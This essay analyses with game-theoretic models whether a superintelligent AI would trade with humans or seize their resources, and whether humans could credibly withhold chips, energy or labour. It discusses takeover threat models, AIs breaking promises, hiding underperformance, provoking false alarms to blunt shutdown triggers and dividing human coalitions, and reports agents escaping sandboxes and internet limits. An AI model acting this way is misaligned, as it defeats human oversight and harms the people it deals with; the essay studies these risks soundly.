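The payoffs are only illustrative. If humans and AIs made millions of trades a year, δ from one trade to the next would be very close to 1. The incentive to attack depends on how much trade there is in each period compared with what an attacker could take. At δ = 0.9, a prize of 5,000 is worth the same as 500 a round forever, so trade would have to bring in at least 500 a round to match it.

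The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so it loses everything it earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep most of those earnings. In the appendix's example, an AI that kept the 8 it had earned in two rounds could attack in the third and finish with 18 instead of 12. A long history of profitable trade therefore doesn't protect humans by itself. At every point, future trade has to be worth more than an attack.

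Even when peace pays better, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. A player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or trade can expect 3,000 from attacking. For trading to match that, future trade must be worth at least 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges instead of 1,667. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AIs the rights early, while they are still weak, to show that humans intend to trade.

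In Salib and Goldstein's scheme, courts enforce only the small deals. They accept that nobody could enforce a contract not to attack, since a successful attacker would leave no court to hear the case. The loss of trade has to deter the attack instead. Humans don't need to make a credible threat, because an AI that had destroyed humanity couldn't trade with it. But the model leaves out the possibility that an AI takes over the courts and keeps people working on worse terms.

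### What changes as the AI gets stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are very roughly at the human level. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a war. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that humans consider for rights are much stronger than this.

The losses from a war and the value of trade both restrain a moderately powerful AI. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the losses with a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side would have a 50% chance of winning. Each side could then expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 2%, the AI could expect about 93% by fighting, so humans could keep at most about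 7%.

This protection comes from humans' ability to do harm and disappears as they lose it. Salib and Goldstein suggest preserving that ability, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. A party that can only withhold cooperation has to rely entirely on the value of trade.

The rights could also make matters worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years and use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs with these rights from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from buying weapons or political influence. Such rules might slow the AI's growth in power, but they work only while courts can still enforce them against it.

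### Four cases of an AI that wants zinc

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) considers AIs that no court or government can restrain. The AI it describes gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and each case in the paper puts them in a worse position than the last.

If humans can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity, the AI will trade when it knows they would rather punish it than put up with the theft, even if doing so also hurts them. This doesn't help a party that is too weak to punish.

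In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI steals everything, it gets S once and then s in every later round, because people leave. If it takes less, which Thompson calls skimming, they stay and it gets T every round. It prefers to skim if δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s), which is the condition from the running example with S as the 10 from a breach, T as x and s as p. Flight keeps s low only if what the AI wants can move, which is true of engineers but not of mines or farmland. The rivals must also be willing to compete for people, and Thompson accepts that they might collude instead.

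In the third case, a single AI dominates and people have nowhere to flee. People who lose everything have little reason to produce more, so the same inequality applies, with T now a tax. Suppose stealing everything yields S = 10 once and s = 2 in each later period, while taxing yields T = 4 every period. The AI taxes if δ is at least 0.75. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 to it, while stealing everything is worth 10 + 18 = 28.

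The AI here is again Olson's stationary bandit, and it isn't keeping any bargain. In this model it never pays for zinc, because taxing always brings in more than trading. Thompson treats slavery as a version of the same case and notes that a patient owner would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if this raised their output.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson adapts Leeson's model of villages that traded on credit. People produce only what they need to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. The AI pays if β ≥ I / E, where β is its discount factor between paying and receiving the goods, E is the value of the trade to the AI, and I is what it gets by ignoring humans. If E is 4 and I is 3, β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people and leaves them at subsistence.

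Thompson concludes that the worst outcomes require that humans can neither impose sanctions nor leave, and that the AI is impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

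### When patience makes things worse

Thompson's argument for patience depends on the assumption that s is lower than T, so that the AI loses something when people stop producing. Suppose instead that the AI could take over the mines and run them with machines that earn it 5 a round. Then s is 5, and at δ = 0.9 stealing is worth 10 + 45 = 55, compared with 40 from taxing. At δ = 0.99, stealing is worth 505 and taxing is worth 400, so the advantage of stealing grows as the AI becomes more patient.

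A patient AI would also be more willing to pay for machines to replace people. Suppose replacing people costs 50 at the start and then brings in 1 more per round than taxing them. At δ = 0.9, the extra income is worth only 10, so the AI keeps the people. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 100, so the AI replaces them. A patient AI may therefore be gentle with people while they are irreplaceable but very dangerous to them once machines can do their work.

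Payment in advance has the same weakness. If the AI can get zinc more cheaply without humans, I is larger than E and no β below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. People can wait to be paid before they dig up zinc, and they can produce less so that the AI has less to take, but even people living at subsistence occupy land.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. Such an AI would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needs nothing from them. If it would accept a payment, it must want something humans have, which gives it a reason to steal.

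### Why a better worker still hires others

Thompson, Salib and Goldstein all argue that an AI would want human work because of comparative advantage. One producer has a comparative advantage over another in a task if it gives up less by doing that task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is twice as fast, but she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself, so she hires Betty.

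An AI can copy itself, so it may never run short of time, but it could run short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. While its chips are guiding repair robots, they aren't finding primes, so the AI might find more primes if it paid people to maintain its servers. As it gets better at finding primes, it gives up more of them by doing repairs itself. Human help could therefore become more valuable to an AI as the AI improves, even if it is better than humans at everything.

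*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Computers take over all the work that growth depends on but may leave some other work to people. The paper suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), because computing power may go to problems such as fusion energy or asteroid defence.

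As the AI's computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero, even if wages don't fall. Suppose it would take 1,000 units of computing power to do all the work that humans do. If the AI has another 1,000 units, losing human work would halve total output. If it has 999,000, output would fall by 0.1%. People could therefore be as well paid as ever when a worldwide strike would barely affect the AI.

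An earlier paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), found that wages could rise forever if enough tasks always remained too complex for machines. A superintelligence that could do everything would leave no such tasks, and wages would then depend on the cost of computing power, as in Restrepo's model.

### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) thinks ants could do plenty of useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes or chasing away other insects, but that we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that $5 a day would pay for a colony that could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants are therefore a misleading comparison, in Grace's view, for the people who often cite them to doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans, since an AI could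 talk to us.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of Grace's argument that being much weaker than someone doesn't make you useless to them. But Grace concedes that humans may eventually have no skills that an AI lacks, whereas ants can do things humans can't.

Grace also points out that a creature with no skills can still offer to move out of the way. If we could ask ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey, both sides would gain. But such an offer is worth no more to us than the trouble of removing the ants ourselves. A superintelligence might find it very easy to remove people, and would then give them very little to leave.

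The $5 pays for the ants' food but not for the land they live on. This makes little difference in a cafeteria, but a builder who needs the site of an ants' nest will take it without considering whether the ants could earn enough to pay rent.

### The rent on land and energy

Comparative advantage implies that two parties can both gain by trading rather than leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger one does better by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. Alice hires Betty partly because Alice isn't allowed to evict Betty and rent out Betty's office. An AI that could take what people have would compare the value of their work with the value of everything they use.

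Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem. An AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", because people need energy too. An AI short of chips but with plenty of energy could keep people alive and pay them in energy or medicines, since people don't need advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

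The distinction between chips and energy may not last, though. Making chips takes energy, materials, and land for factories. An AI that is short of chips today has a reason to turn other resources into chips, and a patient one can wait for the results. It may then want the land and energy that people use, even if it has no use for them now.

The land that feeds a person could supply an AI with far more power than the person's body uses. Suppose growing one person's food takes 2,000 square metres, and solar panels on the same land would generate an average of 10 watts per square metre. The panels would supply 20 kilowatts, while the person's body runs on about 100 watts. An AI that cared only about output would gain from leaving the land as farmland only if the person's work were worth more than what the AI could do with those 20 kilowatts, after subtracting the cost of the panels and chips.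 People also use land and energy for housing, heating and transport, so a full comparison would favour them less.

These resources put a lower bound on p, because the AI would still have people's land and energy after a breach even if no machine could do their work. The table shows the effect in the running example at δ = 0.9. The first column is what the AI could earn each round from those resources, after the cost of seizing and using them.

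| p from land and energy alone | Smallest share that keeps the AI honest | What is left for humans out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 11.8 | Nothing; the bargain fails |

Humans are in effect paying rent on their own land. If they need at least 2 a round to live on, they can't pay enough once p is above about 7.8, so the bargain fails even though human work is still worth 10 to the two sides together.

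Machines that replace some of this work raise p further. If the AI could earn 3 from the land and 4 from machines doing part of the humans' former work, p would be 7, and humans would have to give up 7.3 of the 10.

Restrepo's measure can be used to compare the computing power needed to replace human work with the computing power that the land and energy used by humans could support. If the land and energy could support more than the replacement would need, human cooperation is worth less to an AI than the resources that keep people alive. There seems to be no general reason to expect the amount needed to replace human work to stay larger as technology improves. People need about as much food as they did a century ago, while chips keep getting more done with the same energy. An AI with huge amounts of energy from elsewhere might put little value on the Earth's farmland, but it might also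 need human work less, so plentiful resources don't settle which is worth more to it.

The AI's share would therefore need regular review. If better machines raised p from 1 to 6, the AI would gain by breaking terms that had once given it enough, even if nobody had misbehaved. Early signs of trouble would include machines that can maintain power stations and chip factories without people, and a growing willingness to pay people to leave their land.

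### Promises made while the AI is weak

While an AI is still weak enough to switch off, humans might agree to let it grow into a superintelligence in return for a promise to spend part of the universe's resources on a good future for humanity. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans shouldn't accept such a deal.

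The first of Yudkowsky and Soares's two reasons is that an AI probably won't value promises for their own sake. They think people have a sense of honour because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an ability to work out when cheating would benefit them. They see little reason to expect an AI's training to produce the same dislike.

A superintelligence that nobody could punish could still have a practical reason to keep its word if humans could withhold something it wanted. A caravan kept trading with villages that couldn't punish it for this reason. The second argument, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word because nobody could punish it, therefore also needs the assumption that humans would have nothing worth withholding. That assumption is plausible for a superintelligence, but it is a separate claim about p.

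That assumption is easier to accept because humans give the AI what it wants most, the chance to grow, before it has to do anything in return. Humans are like a mining company that builds the whole mine before it is paid anything.

Suppose the grown AI produces 1,000 a round and has promised humans 100 of it, while their continuing work adds 10. If the AI breaks the promise, it saves 100 a round and loses at most 10, so the promise was never self-enforcing, even if the AI made it sincerely. Even if p is otherwise 0, an AI with a discount factor δ of 0.9 would give humans no more than 9 a round to keep them working.

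An AI might want to bind itself to keep a deal so that humans would agree to it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that will be destroyed by a rival developer's AI unless it can persuade humans to release it in time. But humans have no way to tell a real commitment from a lie or a mistake. They would have to treat an AI that would keep its word the same as one that wouldn't, so an AI gains nothing by being honest.

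Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting an AI to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying makes sense only if there is at least an 80% chance the car works. If the sellers can see that you know nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones. A seller's promises don't help, and neither does your need for a car. An AI could offer tools for inspecting its own mind, but humans would have to find out whether the tools worked.

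In theory, better inspection would solve the problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot that can read another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two superintelligences might be able to read each other this way, but humans can't read an AI well enough, and they would also have to predict what it would become.

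This last difficulty is the main reason a deal with a weak AI doesn't bind the strong one. The weak AI may sincerely intend to keep its promise, perhaps because training taught it to talk and act like an honourable person. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should treat the later, much more capable system as a different person, who may not feel bound by what the earlier one agreed to. They compare it to an adult deciding whether to keep a promise made at the age of four, though they warn against taking this analogy too far. They write in a shorter answer on the same site that leverage over a weak AI can't limit the options it will have as a superintelligence.

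Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of treaties that European powers and settlers made with Native Americans and broke once the tribes could no longer resist. At that point, the Europeans were effectively playing the last round of the game. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements and that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. But it would be risky to rely on an AI having whatever made those people keep their word.

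### Protection from other AIs

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs might respect human property even if human work had become worthless. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each would have reason to fear being robbed next, and the loss of trust could ruin the economy they all depended on. Assadi compares this to the other American states, which could easily seize Alaska's wealth but would undermine everyone's property rights by doing so. This would lower p without humans withholding anything, so it avoids the problem of rent on land and energy. But the restraint depends entirely on what AIs expect of one another, and Assadi accepts that it would fail if one AI became dominant or if AIs could coordinate almost perfectly. It would also fail if AIs came to trust a rule that protected only their own property, because they could then rob humans without fear of being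 robbed themselves. Humans might encourage a better rule by giving AIs property rights early, but they couldn't enforce it later by refusing to trade.

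## Whether humans could carry out a threat to stop cooperating

If a superintelligence still wanted something from people that it couldn't seize or make for itself, its payoff after a breach, p, would be low. It would then have a good reason to keep its word if it expected people to stop supplying that thing after a breach. But people would also lose whatever the AI was doing for them. Even when p is 0, a weaker party in the running example will hold out for compensation only if its exit cost, d, is at most 30. For humanity, d depends on how well people could live without the AI.

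### What people would have to stop supplying

Stopping could mean withholding any of five things, and different people control each of them.

| What people supply | Who would have to stop | What would weaken the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers in very large numbers | Many of them need the pay |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | Homes and hospitals may share the same supply |
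| Chips | A few manufacturers, their suppliers and the states that license exports | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Data | Firms, laboratories and individuals | The AI keeps the copies it has |
| Legal recognition | Courts, legislatures and banks | It matters only while the AI deals with people who obey courts |

Withholding chips would probably hurt the AI most, but the harm would build slowly. Suppose the whole 10 in the running example comes from chips that people make and replace, and that after a breach the AI keeps everything the old chips produce. At δ = 0.9, the bargain holds only if p is at most 3.33. If a fifth of the old chips fail each round, p is about 2.9 and the bargain holds. If only a tenth fail each round, p is 4.7 and the AI does better by breaking the bargain, even though its chips will eventually run out.

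The AI could withhold its services too. It would have little reason to keep running hospitals for people who had stopped making its chips, so each side would wait for the other to give in.

### How dependence could grow

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force because employers could do without the strikers. Boycotts would weaken too, because consumers would have a smaller share of the money.

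Those changes raise p, but the paper also describes changes that would raise d. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to diagnose patients has less reason to spend ten years studying medicine, so d can rise before AI does the work. In the most extreme case, the economy serves AI so completely that it no longer maintains the supply chains that keep people alive.

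No one seems to have measured what a society would lose by giving up AI in the sectors that matter most. The losses per round in this table are invented to show how d might grow.

| | AI advises, but people do the work | AI does most of the work, but people can take over | Few people can still do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Medicine | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Finance | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Defence | 0 | 4 | 6 |
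| Total d | 4 | 20 | 38 |
| Highest p at which people would hold out | 2.9 | 1.1 | None |

In the last column, people would forgive a breach even if the AI got nothing without them. They would reach that point sooner than the table implies if p also rose, as it would if the AI learned to do their jobs.

Adding up the losses in each sector separately probably underestimates d, because the sectors depend on one another. Suppose people could restore four-fifths of farming, of transport and of the payment system. If food reaches the shops only when all three work, and their failures are independent, about half of it would arrive.

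Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives, not a forecast based on data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, humans might keep some skills. But d could still rise for years as more organisations adopted existing AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the danger and stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion. They also think people might remain rich for a long time while losing influence. A rising standard of living would then be poor evidence that people could still carry out a threat to stop cooperating.

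### Pausing a project and replacing a model

Companies have recently shown that they can stop an AI project quickly. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The halt came after an AI agent got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

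It was OpenAI's second such halt in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

The September halt barely affected the public, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other companies kept running. One firm bore the burden, made the decision and could end the pause when it liked. Refusing to deal with a superintelligence would be much more like switching off the services that OpenAI left on.

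A US congressional investigation of Chinese AI models offers some evidence of what carrying out such a threat would involve. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the investigators' warning that if the models become established in American companies, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with another committee, based this warning partly on the history of Huawei's network equipment. Another congressional committee called the equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

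The companies' own estimates were less alarming. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had one difficult case, a Chinese model embedded in a larger system, which it thought would take six months to replace. It thought it could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. The longer figure of several years is a warning about what might happen.

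Both figures are for replacing one AI model with another. If DoorDash had to replace its models with people, it would need to hire and train them while other companies were looking for the same people. But nobody would starve if DoorDash closed for six months. Neither the pause nor the investigation involved a superintelligence, so they are better evidence of how quickly organisations can act than of how much a real refusal would hurt.

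The investigation also found that a buyer may not know which model it depends on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only after an independent developer identified it. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that people encounter AI without realising it when a pharmacy texts them about a prescription or a bank asks about an unusual purchase. A society that doesn't know where it uses AI can't estimate its own d very well, and it might discover which services depended on AI only after they stopped working.

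### Why firms and states might not stop together

A boycott works only if its members lose something by breaking it and the target can't replace them. Each firm or state supplying a superintelligence could gain by continuing while the others stopped, since it would keep the AI's services and could charge more for what it sold.

AI companies already describe a similar problem among themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI has since said that it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that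 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described three proposals to employees. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every developer to agree.

Good intentions don't necessarily make it easier to stop cooperating. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how employees of Anthropic, another AI company, could come to see staying ahead as a moral duty. If they think their company is safer than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it in front, and Zarkesh found that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed very high. This is one former employee's account, but a government could reason the same way about a superintelligence and keep supplying it so that a worse government didn't become its main partner.

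A boycott is easier to organise when few suppliers have to join it. If each supplier independently has a 95% chance of holding firm, and the AI needs only one to give in, the boycott has a 36% chance of holding with 20 suppliers and an 86% chance with three. Humans would therefore do better to withhold chips, which have fewer suppliers, than labour, as long as the AI hasn't stored too many chips. But three suppliers are easier to bribe or threaten than millions of workers.

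The governments that would have to lead a boycott might also have less and less reason to. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to represent its citizens. Such a state would cut off its own revenue by joining a boycott, perhaps over a breach that had hurt only its citizens.

Going first is less risky if the party that stops cooperating can resume when nobody follows. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited pause of this kind in AI development, in which one company stops research on new capabilities, moves the staff to other work and resumes if no one else pauses. The company can define the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. A single chip manufacturer could suspend deliveries on the same terms. If the other manufacturers kept delivering, it would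 lose some sales, but it could resume deliveries instead of continuing a failed boycott.

### Agreeing that a breach has happened

Before people stop cooperating, they have to agree that the AI has broken the bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that humans and AIs lack the shared focal points that help human enemies keep their conflicts limited. A focal point, an idea from Thomas Schelling, is an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. A shoreline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as one.

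The argument uses a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so limited war is worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose it too. A focal point can create that confidence without any discussion.

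Many focal points work because both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy civilians so that the enemy will spare its own. But an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein adds that tit for tat requires some action that counts as doing the same thing back.

Goldstein's markers are limits on escalation in a war, and the paper covers AIs with roughly human-level power. Goldstein says strategic models of conflict don't apply to systems vastly stronger than people, just as they don't apply to someone stepping on an anthill. The argument therefore needs adapting before it is much use for understanding trade with a superintelligence.

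The point about tit for tat seems weaker for trade, because a merchant robbed by a king only has to stay away, not rob him in return. People could likewise stop delivering chips in response to any kind of breach by the AI.

Recognising the breach is a more serious difficulty. If an AI promised to leave a tenth of the world's electricity for people, they could check with a meter. But if it promised to do its best to cure cancer, they might never find out that it was holding back. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence differently, so even an honest AI might disagree with people about what it owed. People would also disagree with one another, and those who depended most on the AI would have a motive to believe its explanation.

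One of Goldstein's remedies, taken from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a price list before any conflict starts. In a war, the list might match each human city to a particular group of computers. In trade, chip deliveries could fall by a fifth if the AI used 5% more electricity than agreed, and stay at that level until it paid compensation. Both sides would know in advance what counted as a breach, and the first response would be small enough for the threat to be credible.

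### Keeping the exit cost low

People could keep d down by storing essential goods and staying able to farm, treat patients and process payments without the AI. Competition makes this difficult. If keeping trained staff as a fallback adds 5% to a firm's costs and its profit margin is only 4%, the firm can't afford them unless its rivals have to keep them too. Governments would probably need to require fallbacks, as they might require a hospital to have a generator, but a government that did so alone would raise its own country's prices.

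Fallbacks might still be worthwhile for society as a whole. Suppose people use 1 of their 6 each round to maintain them, and this cuts d from 38 to 20. Their refusal then becomes credible when p is about 1 or less, whereas without fallbacks it isn't credible at all.

Some fallbacks might be fairly cheap. People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and IANS points out that it keeps working even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. A hospital could use a modest open-weight model for its records and the superintelligence only for harder problems. It would then lose much less by refusing to deal with the superintelligence.

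However, a hostile superintelligence may be able to disable fallbacks that run on a network. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker, reportedly using an AI hacking tool, breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in the autumn of 2026. The most reliable fallbacks are therefore likely to be disconnected from the internet or to need no computers, which makes them slower and more expensive.

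Reserves help people wait out a boycott, but an AI that expected one could build up its own reserves before breaking the bargain. If it could last for several rounds without new supplies, people would give in first unless d was very small. Unusually large orders for chips or spare parts would be a warning sign, although a growing AI might place the same orders for innocent reasons.

Agreed triggers would settle in advance when to stop. Irving warns that companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence, but a promise to pause under certain conditions may require them to. OpenAI's September halt followed an unusually clear event, in which its agent reached a system it should have been unable to reach. Triggers should be equally easy to check.

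False alarms become harder to tolerate as people depend more on the AI. When people stop cooperating for one round, they lose the 6 they would have earned plus d. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, the average loss is 0.5 a round when d is 4 and 1.3 when d is 20. People who depend heavily on the AI will want to make the trigger less sensitive, and the AI could encourage them by setting it off a few times with behavior that looked harmless.

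An AI could also try to divide its partners. Schelling observed that twenty people can overpower a man with only six bullets, but only if they can coordinate. Goldstein uses the example to suggest keeping AIs from coordinating, and a superintelligence could do the same to people. It might privately offer a cure for a disease to the country where the disease was most common. Countries could resist such offers better if they shared their reserves with whichever of them would suffer most, but they would have to share with rivals as well as friends.

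Even an agreement to maintain fallbacks could be hard to reach. Goldstein argues that compromise over an AI's off-switch is unusually difficult because whoever gives way becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Fallbacks pose a similar problem, since they would make it easier for people to stop cooperating later. But the AI wouldn't need to oppose fallbacks openly if the food and medicine it supplied were so cheap that people let their own production lapse.

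Regular trial shutdowns, in which a city or an industry did without the AI for a few days, would give a much better estimate of d than any calculation. They would also keep people in practice at working without the AI. But the AI could observe the results too, and if a trial went badly, it would learn that people were unlikely to carry out their threat.
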